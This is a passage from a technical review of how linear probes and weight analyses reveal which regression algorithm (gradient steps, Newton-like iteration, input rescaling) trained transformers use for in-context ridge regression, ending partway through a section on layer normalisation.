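The researcher can run the sweep on artificial hidden states that contain the target for a known λ, mixed by a random matrix and with some noise added, to see whether the method recovers that λ. The researcher can also train several networks at different noise levels. If the probes detect regularisation, the best λ should rise in line with σ²/τ².

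### The probe's own penalty

Researchers often fit linear probes by ridge regression too, which adds a second regularisation strength, here called the penalty. This penalty limits the size of the probe's weights and is unrelated to the λ in the target.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) examined what goes wrong when a probe has no penalty. They split the hidden states into principal directions, which are uncorrelated with each other. An unpenalised probe gives each direction a weight equal to its covariance with the target divided by its variance. In a finite sample, even an irrelevant direction has a small covariance with the target, and dividing that covariance by a tiny variance can produce a large weight.

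For example, with 10,000 prompts, a target with standard deviation 1, and an irrelevant direction with standard deviation 0.001, the covariance that arises by chance is typically about 0.00001. Dividing this by the direction's variance gives a weight of about 10. Ridge regression adds the penalty, divided by the number of prompts, to the variance before dividing. A penalty of 100 reduces the weight to about 0.001, while a useful direction with variance 1 loses only 1% of its weight.

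A probe can predict accurately on held-out data even when the directions it finds have little effect on the network's output. One of their experiments used a small transformer trained on sequences from a hidden Markov process with three states. The target was the probability of each state given the sequence, which, like the ridge formula, has an exactly known value. On held-out sequences, the unpenalised probe's error was 0.00043, less than a tenth of the penalised probe's 0.0049. But changing the transformer's hidden states along the unpenalised probe's directions had almost no effect on its output, while changes along the penalised probe's directions mostly had the predicted effect.

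In the language model Llama-2-7B, where the target was a person's year of birth, held-out data did expose the fault. The unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training prompts to 0.38 on new ones, while the penalised probe's error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28.

Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the penalty by its effect in interventions instead of by accuracy. They prove that unpenalised probes are prone to this fault, but the evidence that a penalty fixes it comes only from these two networks. The more accurate probe may be good enough for a researcher who only wants to know whether a layer contains the preconditioned query. The penalty matters more if the researcher then plans to edit the directions the probe found.

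### Controls for the probe and the architecture

An untrained network with the same architecture is a simple control. Belinkov reports that probes can extract a good deal of information even from networks with random weights. In the regression problem, an untrained network still carries the query from layer to layer, and its random layers add mixtures of the inputs and outputs. Only the difference in probe performance between the trained and untrained networks can come from training.

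Control tasks are harder to transfer because Hewitt and Liang assigned random tags to words, which recur across sentences, and Gaussian inputs never recur. For continuous targets, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the targets among the examples and reports 1 minus the ratio of the probe's error on the real targets to its error on the shuffled ones. A probe that does not overfit can do no better on shuffled targets than predict their mean, so for squared errors this measure is about the same as R². Shuffling also breaks the link between the target and the raw query, so it cannot reveal the main confound.

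A more selective shuffle would keep that link. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem, where a hidden state's success rate depends on its position in a chain of reasoning. One of its controls shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, so a probe gains nothing from detecting the position.

The equivalent for ridge regression is to multiply each query by the regularised inverse from a different prompt of the same length. For 100 examples in ten dimensions and λ = 0, a linear probe can still score 0.89 on this swapped target, because the raw query predicts it as well as it predicts the real one. Any higher score on the real target must come from the prompt's own examples.

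Akyürek and colleagues used another kind of control, a second network trained on prompts in which every weight was 1. That network only had to add up the entries of each input, so it did not need to learn anything in context. They then probed it on prompts with random weights. The comparison is useful but not entirely fair, because the control network had not been trained on prompts like these, and that alone could have raised its probe error.

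Selectivity can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new type of probe reached 74.48% accuracy on a control task with random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. This small gap made it the least selective probe in the study, although another test had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a representation cannot encode random tags. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as a standard check, but it should not be the only one.

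### How much data does the probe need?

A probe that only has to read out a stored quantity should need less training data than one that has to learn matrix inversion. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turn this idea into a measure, the length of the message a sender needs to transmit the targets to a receiver who already has the hidden states. In their online version, the sender and receiver train the same probe on the data sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next portion, so the total message is shorter when the probe learns quickly.

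In their part-of-speech experiment on the first layer of a language model, a nonlinear probe reached 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the random one. The message lengths were much further apart, at 96 and 515 kilobits. Description length also gave consistent results across ten probe designs, whereas accuracy did not. The method remains in use, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

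Voita and Titov define their measure for labels from a fixed set. For continuous targets, the probe can predict a Gaussian distribution for each entry, and halving the squared error then saves half a bit per entry. Plotting the held-out error against the number of training prompts is simpler. If the preconditioned query is an exact linear function of a hidden state with 512 entries, an unpenalised linear probe needs at most 513 prompts to learn that function.

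### Rival targets

A probe may score well on the ridge weights even if the network computed something similar instead, such as the OLS weights or the result of a few gradient steps. The researcher should therefore fit the same probe to each rival target and compare the scores on the same prompts.

This works only if the targets differ by more than a linear map. In the two-point example, two gradient steps give the weights (0.8, 0.8), which are 0.8 times the ridge weights (1, 1). If every prompt had those inputs, a linear probe could not distinguish the two. The researcher can check for this before running the network by fitting a linear map from each rival target to the main one. If that map has an R² of 0.99, the probe scores are unlikely to separate the two targets.

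The true task weights are an especially useful rival target for the probe. Without noise and with at least d examples, they equal the OLS weights, so probing cannot distinguish a property of the task from the result of an algorithm. Noise makes the true weights differ from the estimates. With 20 examples in 20 dimensions and equal noise and prior variances, for instance, the ridge weights explain only about 80% of the variance of the true weights. If a layer contains the ridge weights, a probe should do clearly better on them than on the true weights.

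If the main target and a rival remain closely correlated, the researcher can subtract the part of the main target that the rival predicts linearly and probe for the rest. A layer that contains only the rival should then score close to zero.

### Decodability does not show use

As Belinkov points out, the researcher trains the probe separately from the network, so the probe's score does not depend on how later layers use the hidden state. Each transformer layer adds to the hidden state it receives, so a vector from an early layer can persist through later layers that never use it.

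Networks can also encode quantities that their task does not require. Belinkov describes an experiment with models trained on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the models' hidden states. A transformer might similarly encode some form of the preconditioned query without using it to make predictions. A later section covers interventions that test for this.

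### A checklist

1. State the target, λ, layer, token position and prompt length before fitting any probe.
2. Draw new inputs and weights for every prompt, and keep training and test prompts separate.
3. Use prompts that resemble the training data but have covariance matrices with a wide range of eigenvalues in varying directions.
4. Calculate how well the raw query, XᵀXx, the moment vector and the rival targets predict the main target linearly.
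5. Fit a linear probe and a small neural network with few hidden units. Report both, along with the penalty and how it was chosen.
6. Report R² for every layer, including the input layer, and the share of the remaining variance that each later layer explains.
7. Repeat the analysis on an untrained network, on a target with regularised inverses swapped between prompts, and on a hand-built network known to contain the target.
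8. Plot the held-out error against the number of training prompts.
9. For claims about λ, sweep it on prompts where the targets differ, subtract the input-layer score at each value, and check that the best λ changes with the training noise.
10. Repeat the experiment with several independently trained networks.
11. Describe a positive result as decodability until an intervention shows that the prediction depends on the decoded quantity.

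## What have the probes found?

Probes have recovered four quantities from trained transformers: the moment vector, the least-squares weights, an approximation of the preconditioned query, and the ridge prediction. None of the three studies probed for the regularised inverse. Their best controls show that the networks combine information from across the prompt in ways the probes alone could not, but these controls rarely distinguish ridge regression from similar methods.

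### The moment vector and the weights

Akyürek and colleagues probed a network trained on four-dimensional problems. The targets were the moment vector and the OLS weights, both calculated from the pairs so far. They used the position-averaging probes from the previous section, with either a linear layer or a neural network of 512 hidden units on top.

Both targets were hard to decode from the input layer. The moment vector became decodable around layer 7 and the weights around layer 12. For both, the small neural network was more accurate than the linear layer. The researchers concluded that the transformer encodes these quantities nonlinearly, whereas their hand-built constructions store them as plain entries of the hidden state. (The abstract mentions "moment matrices", but the probed quantity was the vector Xᵀy, not the covariance matrix.)

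The probes relied mainly on the token for the latest output or, once the prompt contained four pairs, evenly on the tokens for the later outputs. A probe that reads mainly one token cannot compute the moment vector by summing products across many tokens, so the transformer must have computed the sum. Finding the information at the output tokens is also consistent with a network that forms the weights before the query arrives.

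The moment vector appears in earlier layers than the weights, but this order is weaker evidence because a network that ran gradient descent throughout would also show it. In gradient descent from zero, the first step is proportional to the moment vector, and later steps approach the least-squares weights. In the two-point example, the first weights (1.6, 1.2) are 0.4 times the moment vector (4, 3).

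The two targets overlap as well. On noise-free prompts with n ≥ d pairs, a linear probe with access to nothing but the moment vector explains a fraction

n/(n + d + 1)

of the variance of the weights. In four dimensions, that is 44% with 4 pairs, 80% with 20 and 89% with 40. On long prompts, layer 7 should therefore already give a fairly good estimate of the weights, and only the remaining 11% can show that later layers did more.

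If the probed prompts were noise-free, like most in the paper, the OLS weights equal the task's true weights at 37 of the 40 prompt lengths. A good probe score at those lengths is weak evidence that the model computes OLS and gives almost no information about λ.

It is also unclear how much of the weight calculation the nonlinear probe did itself. In four dimensions, the covariance matrix has only ten distinct entries. A layer that held these and the moment vector would have everything needed to calculate the weights, and a probe with 512 hidden units could learn to approximate the solution. Layer 7 apparently did not hold all of this in an accessible form, because the weights became decodable only in later layers. The layers in between must have added something, but it could have been the covariance matrix rather than the weights.

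Probe errors were significantly higher for the control network, which was trained on prompts in which every weight was 1 and so did not need the outputs in the prompt. The comparison shows that the main network combines inputs with outputs and that the probe could not do this by itself, but it does not test whether the network inverts a matrix.

A closer control would be a network trained to output the query times the moment vector, which uses the same information but requires no matrix inverse. If a probe recovered the weights equally well from that network, its success on the main network would not be evidence that the main network computes an inverse.

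### Could one token hold the inverse?

A hidden size of 16 was enough for ridge-like predictions in eight dimensions, but it is too small to give each of the inverse's 36 distinct entries its own coordinate at one token. The gap is wider in sixteen dimensions, where the inverse has 136 distinct entries and Akyürek and colleagues found that a hidden size of 32 was enough.

The limit is stricter for any linear readout of the hidden state. One of the 36 degrees of freedom sets the overall size of the inverse, and the other 35 describe how it differs from a multiple of the identity. For Gaussian inputs with no preferred direction, those 35 components have equal variance, so a linear probe on 16 numbers can recover at most 16 of them, or 46% of that variance. In sixteen dimensions, the limit is 32 of 135 components, or 24%. A nonlinear code could in principle store more, but it would need high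 numerical precision, and Liu and colleagues found that trained transformers are imprecise even at multiplication.

The inverse could still be spread across the prompt's tokens. With a hidden size of 16, the 16 tokens of an eight-pair prompt together hold 256 numbers. In the spread-out version of Newton's iteration, each input token needs to store little more than its input xᵢ and the vector Mxᵢ. Together these take up 2d numbers, or 16 when d = 8 and 32 when d = 16.

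These totals exactly match the hidden sizes of the smallest successful networks, but this is probably a coincidence because the researchers tried only powers of two, starting at 16. A token would also need 2d numbers to hold an input and the current weights, or an input and the preconditioned query. The hidden sizes are therefore evidence against a network storing a complete inverse at one token, but they do not show which of the other methods it uses.

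### The preconditioned query in sequences of states

Von Oswald and colleagues looked for the preconditioned query in transformers trained on sequences instead of separate pairs. Each sequence came from a linear dynamical system, in which a matrix W multiplies a ten-dimensional state at every step. They drew a new random orthogonal W for each sequence of 50 states, and the transformer had to predict the next state from the states so far.

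Each state is the output for the state before it and the input for the state after it. The current state is the query. Least squares applies as before, except that the outputs are vectors, so the fitted weights form a 10 × 10 matrix.

The researchers probed two kinds of network. One had six layers of linear attention and received each state together with the previous one. The other was a standard seven-layer transformer with softmax attention. It received one state per token, so it had to match inputs with outputs itself.

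Its first layer does this matching. A linear probe recovered the previous state almost perfectly from that layer's output. The error rose quickly when the same kind of probe was used for states further back, so its success on the previous state is unlikely to be an artefact. The layer's attention also fell almost entirely on the current and previous tokens.

In both networks, linear probes for the preconditioned query and for the next state became more accurate with depth and with sequence length.

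The improvement with length is weak evidence. The covariance matrix grows with every new state, so the entries of the preconditioned query shrink roughly as 1/t and their variance as 1/t². The variance falls by a factor of about 25 between steps 10 and 50. The paper describes the probes as minimising mean squared error, so unless the reported errors are divided by the target's variance, they would fall with length even in a network that only passed on its input. The improvement with depth does not have this problem, because all layers have the same target at a given step.

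### How much does the current state explain?

According to the formula in the previous section, the raw query alone explains 77% of the preconditioned query's variance when there are 49 independent Gaussian inputs in ten dimensions and λ = 0. If the same figure applied here, most of the probes' success could come from the raw input.

However, states from one orthogonal system are far from independent. W mostly rotates the state within five perpendicular planes, so the covariance matrix of a long sequence has about the same eigenvalue in both directions of a plane. That eigenvalue depends on how much of the starting state lies in the plane, which varies widely between the planes of a sequence. The planes also change from one sequence to the next, so the inverse is much harder to replace with a fixed multiple of the identity.

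For noise-free sequences with 49 earlier states and λ = 1, the current state explains about a third of the variance of the exact preconditioned query. Adding one multiplication by the covariance matrix raises this to about half, and every further multiplication adds less. Repeated multiplication would therefore produce a gradual improvement over six or seven layers.

These estimates depend heavily on λ. The current state explains about 20% of the variance at λ = 0.1 and about 60% at λ = 10. The paper's description of its probing method includes neither the value of λ nor a comparison with the raw input. Noise in the states would also make the target easier to predict, because it adds variation in the planes where the starting state was small.

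The current state probably explains more of a probe target computed with the six-step Chebyshev approximation than of one computed with the exact inverse. The approximation is likely to be least accurate in planes with very small eigenvalues, where the exact inverse differs most from a multiple of the identity. A six-layer linear-attention network can also come much closer to a six-step polynomial than to a true inverse, so the probe results support, at most, the claim that the network computes an iterative approximation.

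One experiment by von Oswald and colleagues serves as a control for the raw input. They trained six-layer linear-attention networks on sequences that shared a single W, so the networks could store W in their weights and didn't need to infer it from the prompt. Probes for the preconditioned query did much worse on these networks and barely improved with depth.

This control is useful because it roughly measures what the raw state alone can explain. W is fixed, so a network that has learned it can pass on either the current state or its product with W, and both give a linear probe the same information as the raw state. The probe scored clearly higher on the main networks than on the control. The researchers describe this control for linear attention, so the case for the softmax transformer rests more on its improvement with depth.

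### A hybrid of two methods

Probes for the next state provide evidence that probes for the preconditioned query cannot. In the construction that von Oswald and colleagues proved possible, every layer before the last transforms only the query, and the last layer brings in the outputs. If a trained transformer uses this construction, probes for the next state should fail until the last layer.

The reason is that W and −W are equally likely in the training data. For the same current state, they give the same covariance matrix but opposite next states, so the preconditioned query contains no linear information about the next state. Since probes for the next state improved layer by layer, the earlier layers must already have been using the outputs.

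Von Oswald and colleagues describe the learned method as a hybrid that improves the prediction and the preconditioning of the problem at the same time. The next-state probes only partly support this description, because any deep network trained to predict the next state might refine its prediction gradually, whatever algorithm it uses. The probes for the preconditioned query are more specific evidence, because the training loss does not include that quantity.

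The researchers repeated the probes in several other settings:

- When the eigenvalues of W lay between 0.3 and 0.9, linear-attention networks again showed better decoding with depth and length. The states in such systems tend to shrink towards zero, so the improvement with length means even less here.
- When each token showed only five numbers from a fifteen-dimensional state, the seven-layer transformer's first layer copied several earlier observations. The probe target used five observations joined into one vector, and decoding again improved with depth.
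- When a random neural network transformed the state before each multiplication by W, the probe target used the transformed states. Decoding improved with depth there too.

The last two settings make the result more general, but their targets also contain more structure that the network did not receive directly. For the partially observed systems, a probe could do better at later layers partly because those layers gather more of the past observations. A separate probe for the joined observations at each layer would show how much of the improvement this explains.

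### Regression on top of a learned representation

In the experiments so far, the network could apply regression almost directly to its inputs. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, studied a harder problem, where the output is a linear function of a fixed nonlinear transformation of the input. The transformation Φ was a random neural network with one to four layers, the same for every prompt. Only the weight vector w changed:

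y = w·Φ(x) + noise.

The best predictor computes Φ for every input and then runs ridge regression on the results with λ = σ²/τ². A 12-layer transformer with a hidden size of 256 consistently came close to this predictor's error. The inputs had 20 dimensions, and each prompt had 41 pairs.

Since Φ never changes, the network can learn it during training, but it has to redo the regression for each prompt. Guo and colleagues used linear probes to test whether the network computes Φ(x) and performs the regression in different layers. They probed for Φ(x) at the input tokens and at the output tokens, and for the ridge prediction at the input tokens.

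At the input tokens, Φ(x) was easiest to decode after layers 1, 3, 4 and 5 when Φ had one, two, three and four layers, respectively. It appeared at the output tokens in layers 5 and 6, with a higher error. The probe error for Φ(x) then rose in the upper layers, while the error for the ridge prediction fell steadily with depth. In the clearest case, with a four-layer Φ, the transformer computed Φ(x) by layer 5, copied it to the output token in layer 6, and began to improve its prediction in layer 7.

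For a one-layer Φ, the simplest of these targets, a linear probe on the raw input explains about 74% of the variance in Φ(x), before Guo and colleagues' final rescaling of Φ(x) to length 1. The raw input could therefore account for much of a probe's success on this target. But it cannot explain why the best layer for probing moves deeper as Φ gains layers, or why Φ(x) reaches the output tokens later than the input tokens in the deeper networks.

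The probe for the ridge prediction is less informative about ridge regression. Its target is a single number that the trained network outputs almost exactly, so a linear probe must succeed in the final layers. The gradual improvement in earlier layers is consistent with gradient descent, Newton's iteration or a learned approximation. Unlike a probe for the weights or the preconditioned query, this probe cannot distinguish the two orders of calculation. Guo and colleagues also fitted each probe on tokens from all prompt lengths together, so its average error can hide differences between short and long prompts.

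They also ran a more direct test, of the upper layers alone. They took a transformer trained with a three-layer Φ, discarded its first four layers and froze the rest. They then gave the remaining layers ordinary 20-dimensional linear regression problems, with a small trainable layer in front to convert the tokens to the right format.

With a one-layer transformer as the converter, the upper layers solved these problems almost optimally. When trained alone, that converter had an error of 1.01, about the same as always predicting zero. Simple linear converters gave worse but still useful predictions, and copying each input into its output's token helped slightly. The upper layers can therefore do linear regression without the original Φ. The experiment does not show how they do it, or whether they compute an inverse.

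Guo and colleagues also trained transformers on nonlinear dynamical systems in which each state depends on the three before it. In the network they probed, the previous state reached the current token in layer 3, and the state before that in layer 4. After computing the representations, the network copied the previous representation to the current token, but probes found no trace of older representations. This copying matches the first-layer copying in von Oswald and colleagues' transformers. Across the two studies, pairing each input with its output is the best-supported step of the computation.

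### Weights in one study, the preconditioned query in another

The results of the first two studies are compatible, although they appear to support different orders of calculation. Akyürek and colleagues found the weights at output tokens, and von Oswald and colleagues found an approximation of the preconditioned query, but neither group probed for the other's target. The studies also used tasks that made different orders convenient.

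In the four-dimensional problems, the weights were four numbers, which a network could easily store at one token. In the dynamical systems, the fitted weights formed a matrix with 100 entries, but each hidden state had only 40. The regularised inverse, with 55 distinct entries, was also too large, while the preconditioned query needed only ten. This difference in size may explain why the network transformed the query, and a network trained on the same systems with a much larger hidden state might have behaved differently. Probing for both the weights and the preconditioned query while varying the hidden size and the number of outputs would test this explanation.

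Later work suggests that a high probe score in the last layers could reflect information left over from earlier steps instead of a quantity that the network is about to use. If the hidden states in these networks vary mostly along two directions just before the output, as Hill and colleagues found in theirs, anything else that a probe decodes there must lie mainly in directions with little variance. Emneby and colleagues found unpenalised probes misleading in such directions, and von Oswald and colleagues describe their probes as plain linear regression, which has no penalty.

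The evidence is strongest for the early steps, in which a network pairs inputs with outputs and combines the pairs into something like the moment vector. Von Oswald and colleagues' networks improve with depth, and this result, together with the fixed-W control, makes it likely that networks also multiply repeatedly by the covariance matrix. Neither result requires an exact inverse, and none of these probes measured λ.

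| Study and target | Networks | Probe | Comparison | Finding | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues: moment vector | Trained on 4-dimensional regression | Linear and small neural network, with learned token positions | Network trained with all weights equal to 1 | Decodable around layer 7; nonlinear probe better | Both orders of calculation use it |
| Akyürek and colleagues: OLS weights | Same | Same | Same | Decodable around layer 12; nonlinear probe better | Equal to the true weights on most noise-free prompts |
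| Von Oswald and colleagues: preconditioned query | 6-layer linear attention, 10-dimensional states | Linear, one per layer and step | Networks trained with a single fixed W | Improves with depth; much weaker in the comparison | Target is a six-step approximation with no stated λ |
| Von Oswald and colleagues: preconditioned query | 7-layer softmax transformer, 10-dimensional states | Same | Earlier layers | Improves with depth | Share explained by the raw state |
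| Guo and colleagues: representation Φ(x) | 12-layer softmax transformer, 20-dimensional inputs | Linear, pooled over prompt lengths | Φ with one to four layers | Best layer moves deeper as Φ gains layers | Concerns the step before regression |
| Guo and colleagues: ridge prediction | Same | Same | Upper layers tested alone on linear problems | Improves steadily with depth | Fits any accurate regression method |

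## Which algorithm do the layers follow, and does the network use what the probes find?

Linear probes show that trained networks approach their answers over several layers, but many iterative methods would do the same. To tell these methods apart, researchers have compared layers with solver steps, reduced trained weights to explicit formulas, and replaced parts of networks. Their results rule out the idea that deep networks take one plain gradient step per layer. They favour a method that rescales the inputs at every layer, which can match the accuracy of an inverse without storing one. None of these experiments tests whether changing the regularised inverse inside a network changes its prediction.

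### Matching layers to solver steps

Fu and colleagues measured how quickly predictions improve from layer to layer. They trained a 12-layer softmax transformer with eight heads per layer on up to 40 noise-free pairs in 20 dimensions. They then froze the network and trained a new linear readout for each layer to get its predictions.

They compared each layer with every step of several solvers, using two similarity scores. The first score is the cosine between the layer's and the solver step's error vectors, which list their prediction errors at all positions in a prompt. The second is the cosine between their implied weights. A layer's best match is the solver step with the highest score.

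From layer 3 to layer 9, the number of Newton updates that best matched each layer rose by about three per layer. The last few layers had essentially converged to OLS. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match a layer grew exponentially with depth, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. A 24-layer network converged in the same way. An LSTM, a network that reads the prompt one token at a time, did not improve across layers, and its error resembled that of Newton's iteration after only five updates.

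The network also performed well on ill-conditioned inputs, which had variance 100 in ten random directions and variance 1 in the other ten, with new directions for each prompt. The transformer did about as well as Newton's iteration after 21 updates, the same number as for inputs with equal variances. Gradient descent needed 2,000 steps, far more than 12 layers could perform at one step per layer. But the ten weak directions account for only about 1% of the output variance, so this comparison is informative only about errors well below that level.

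The cosine between two methods' errors can be high even when their predictions differ. With fewer than 20 pairs, the prompt leaves part of w undetermined, so all good methods make nearly the same large errors, and these make up most of the error vector. If a method's predictions differed from those of OLS by a squared error of 0.1 at every position, which is half a percent of the output variance, the cosine would still be about 0.99. The fall in error on longer prompts is better evidence. It was superlinear from layer 3 to layer 8, meaning that each layer removed a larger fraction of the remaining error than the one before.

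The figure of three updates per layer also depends on where Newton's iteration starts. Fu and colleagues start it from a multiple of XᵀX. For 40 pairs in 20 dimensions, the iteration needs about 12 updates to reduce the error to 1% in every direction from a well-scaled start of this kind, compared with 7 from a multiple of the identity. With a faster start, each layer would appear to correspond to fewer updates.

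### Second-order speed from gradient-like steps

First-order methods such as gradient descent use only the slope of the loss. Second-order methods also use its curvature, which for least squares is the matrix XᵀX. Fu and colleagues concluded that transformers learn some second-order method, but not necessarily Newton's iteration. The progress of BFGS, which estimates the inverse of XᵀX from successive gradients, also matched the progress across layers.

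Their construction needs k + 8 layers for k Newton updates, so a 12-layer network could perform only four, which is too few to explain the speed they measured.

Vladymyrov and colleagues found that a variant of gradient descent can also reach second-order rates. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and count it as support for their view, because the variant approximates the inverse implicitly. The variant is GD++, the update that the previous sections' restricted linear transformers perform. Besides taking a gradient step on the prediction, each layer changes every input in the prompt:

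x ← x − c·XᵀXx,

where X contains the inputs as they stand at that layer. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, so the eigenvalues of XᵀX move closer together. Once they are equal, a single gradient step of the right size solves the problem exactly. The outputs need a matching change, so that the same weights still fit the rescaled inputs.

The table applies this method to the two-point example with λ = 0, where the OLS prediction is 3. At every layer, the step size on the query is the reciprocal of the largest eigenvalue, and c is one third of that. The first step removes the error along the eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue, so the last column shows the error left along the other eigenvector.

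| Layer | Condition number before the layer | Prediction after the layer | Error left in the weak direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.85 | 2.67 | 85% |
| 2 | 3.37 | 2.77 | 60% |
| 3 | 1.84 | 2.90 | 27% |
| 4 | 1.22 | 2.98 | 5% |
| 5 | 1.03 | 3.00 | 0.1% |

Plain gradient descent with the first layer's step size would need about 42 steps to become this accurate.

Ordinary gradient descent multiplies one vector by XᵀX per step, so k steps involve powers of XᵀX only up to about k. An attention layer can do this multiplication for every token at once, and the next layer computes its scores from the transformed inputs. The highest power therefore grows exponentially with depth, as in Newton's iteration. This is why the network converges like a second-order method even though each layer resembles a gradient step.

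Much of the dispute is therefore about what to call the algorithm. The convergence rate cannot be used to identify which algorithm the network uses, because methods that compute different internal quantities can converge at the same rate.

The size of the hidden state also helps show which algorithm the layers follow. Fu and colleagues found that 12-layer networks with one head could mimic OLS in 20 dimensions with a hidden size of 32, but not with smaller sizes. The spread-out version of Newton's iteration needs about 40 numbers at each input, which is more than 32. A network that overwrites its inputs needs only about 21 per token, 20 for the rescaled input and one for the output. This suggests rescaling, although a network could also compress the numbers it stores, and it can mimic OLS without matching it exactly.

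### Reading an algorithm from the weights

In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (2025), Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues recovered this rescaling method directly from trained weights. They trained networks of linear attention layers to fill in a missing block of a matrix. Regression is a special case in which each complete column holds an input and its output, and each incomplete column holds a query. Their main task had 18 complete columns, each with an 18-dimensional input and two outputs, plus two queries.

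The researchers simplified the trained networks step by step while checking the error. Cutting the number of heads per layer from eight to one had little effect. The products of the remaining weight matrices were almost diagonal, so three numbers per layer described them. When the researchers wrote each layer as an equation, it was the rescaling update with a separate step size for the query. Weights averaged over ten training runs showed the same pattern. The same basic update also appeared when they restricted communication between heads or limited the attention to a low-dimensional projection.

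The extracted algorithm also reproduced the networks' intermediate states. After each of the four layers, the mean squared difference between the two was at most about 0.0005, roughly half a percent of the variance of the original matrix entries. However, the networks' own squared prediction error was only about 0.001, so the extracted algorithm may still miss something that slightly improves their accuracy.

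Lutz and colleagues object to calling the method gradient descent, because the network never represents a weight vector and improves the conditioning of the data continuously. They point out that, after rescaling, the update of the input matrix A is

A ← ½(3I − AAᵀ)A,

which is a form of Newton–Schulz iteration. Here the inputs are the columns of A, so AAᵀ is the matrix that the rest of the text calls XᵀX. They describe the iteration as implicit matrix inversion. Strictly, it drives all nonzero singular values of A to 1, so it multiplies the inputs by the inverse square root of XᵀX, not by the inverse.

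In the extracted algorithm, the query's token holds a running prediction and the part of the query that the network has not yet dealt with. The token never holds the preconditioned query, even though the final prediction equals that of OLS, which matters when interpreting probes.

In the sequence models that von Oswald and colleagues probed, each state is both a query and an input for later predictions. If such a network rescaled its inputs, the current token could hold (XᵀX)^(−1/2)x. For 49 independent Gaussian inputs in ten dimensions, a linear probe on this vector would explain about 95% of the variance of (XᵀX)⁻¹x, compared with 77% for a probe on the raw query. Rescaled inputs could therefore explain why (XᵀX)⁻¹x is easier to decode at deeper layers. Probing the same layers for (XᵀX)^(−1/2)x would help to show which of the two vectors they hold.

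The proof that the extracted algorithm converges at a second-order rate assumes that the step size adapts to each prompt. In the trained networks, the step sizes are fixed weights whose values suit the largest inputs in a typical training batch. Lutz and colleagues saw occasional spikes in the training loss and attribute them to prompts with unusually large inputs, on which the solver failed to converge.

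The experiment gives no evidence about ridge regression's λ. The researchers added noise of variance 0.01 to half the training prompts, but the weight patterns closely resembled those from noise-free training, and the algorithm's target has no regularisation.

### A compressed network that is hard to interpret

Von Oswald and colleagues had earlier looked for an algorithm in the weights of their own linear-attention networks. For one layer, they could see the single gradient step described above directly in the weights. For six layers, they found an expression with 16 parameters per head, instead of 3,200, that matched the trained network's loss.

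They checked the match by interpolating between the original and simplified weights, measuring the loss at several weighted averages of the two. Networks that reach the same loss in unrelated ways often perform badly when their weights are averaged. Here the loss hardly changed, so the simplification kept the structure that mattered, and the other 99.5% of the parameters contributed very little.

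However, von Oswald and colleagues describe the compressed expression as convoluted and could not connect it exactly to their theoretical construction, so they turned to probes. A short expression shows that the trained network is simple, but it doesn't show that the network implements a known solver.

The attention mask may explain why Lutz and colleagues found a cleaner rule. In their networks, every complete column can attend to all the others, so one transformation applies to the whole prompt. Most probed networks are causal, so each token would need its own transformation, and the rule may not carry over unchanged.

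### From softmax to linear attention

The weight-level results so far concern linear attention, but most trained transformers use softmax attention. To test whether the difference matters, von Oswald and colleagues recorded the outputs of one attention layer in a softmax network, trained a linear attention layer to reproduce them, and replaced the original layer with it.

From the second layer onwards, the modified networks performed nearly as well as the originals once the inputs had enough dimensions. The first layer behaved very differently. This would be expected if it copies the previous token to pair inputs with outputs, because precise copying requires attention to concentrate on one token.

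Softmax is almost linear when its scores are close together. With n scores aᵢ whose average is ā, the attention weights are then approximately

(1 + aᵢ − ā)/n.

For scores of 0.1 and −0.1, the approximation gives weights of 0.55 and 0.45, and the exact values are 0.550 and 0.450. For scores of 2 and −2, it gives 1.5 and −0.5 instead of 0.98 and 0.02. A successful replacement therefore suggests that the layer's scores are normally fairly similar.

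This is evidence against one rival explanation, the induction head, which is a circuit that looks for earlier tokens similar to the current one and copies what followed them. Selecting the best match requires a strongly nonlinear softmax. Von Oswald and colleagues also found that a predictor based on such matching got worse as the input dimension grew, even when sequence length grew in proportion, while regularised least squares was hardly affected.

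The replacement test has limits. The researchers replaced only one attention layer at a time, and small errors might add up if they replaced all of them. They also left the feed-forward networks and layer normalisation in place, which can still perform nonlinear steps such as division.

As sequence length grew, the next-token errors of 3-layer and 7-layer softmax transformers fell almost exactly as the theoretical construction's errors did after 3 and 7 steps, respectively. Von Oswald and colleagues tuned the construction's settings for the best predictions, so the agreement does not come from fitting one curve to the other. But similar average errors do not guarantee similar predictions on individual prompts. Layers also do not correspond one-to-one with steps, because the transformer uses its first layer to pair tokens.

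The networks' mistakes provide more specific evidence. Von Oswald and colleagues gave ordinary regression prompts to transformers they had trained only on sequences of states. A network that pairs each token with the next one correctly matches x₁ with y₁, but also treats x₂ as the output for y₁. It therefore forms n − 1 false associations from a prompt with n pairs.

Least squares on these contaminated pairs had an error curve similar to the transformer's, and both curves rose briefly over the first examples before falling. Accuracy alone would not explain this shared flaw, so the result supports the account in which the network pairs neighbouring tokens and then fits a linear model. It does not show how the network performs the fit.

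### Division by layer normalisation

The iterative methods avoid division, but a transformer can divide using layer normalisation, which divides a hidden state by the standard deviation of its entries. The two studies of regression with one input variable looked for this use of layer normalisation in trained networks. The fitted slope in that problem is C/V, where C is the covariance between the inputs and outputs in the prompt and V is the variance of the inputs.

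Suppose a hidden state contains (V, a, −a, −V), with a much smaller than V. Its standard deviation is close to V/√2, so normalisation turns a into about √2·a/V. With a = 0.02, the result is 0.007 for V = 4 and 0.014 for V = 2. If a network puts a multiple of C in the position of a, normalisation therefore produces the slope, up to a known factor.

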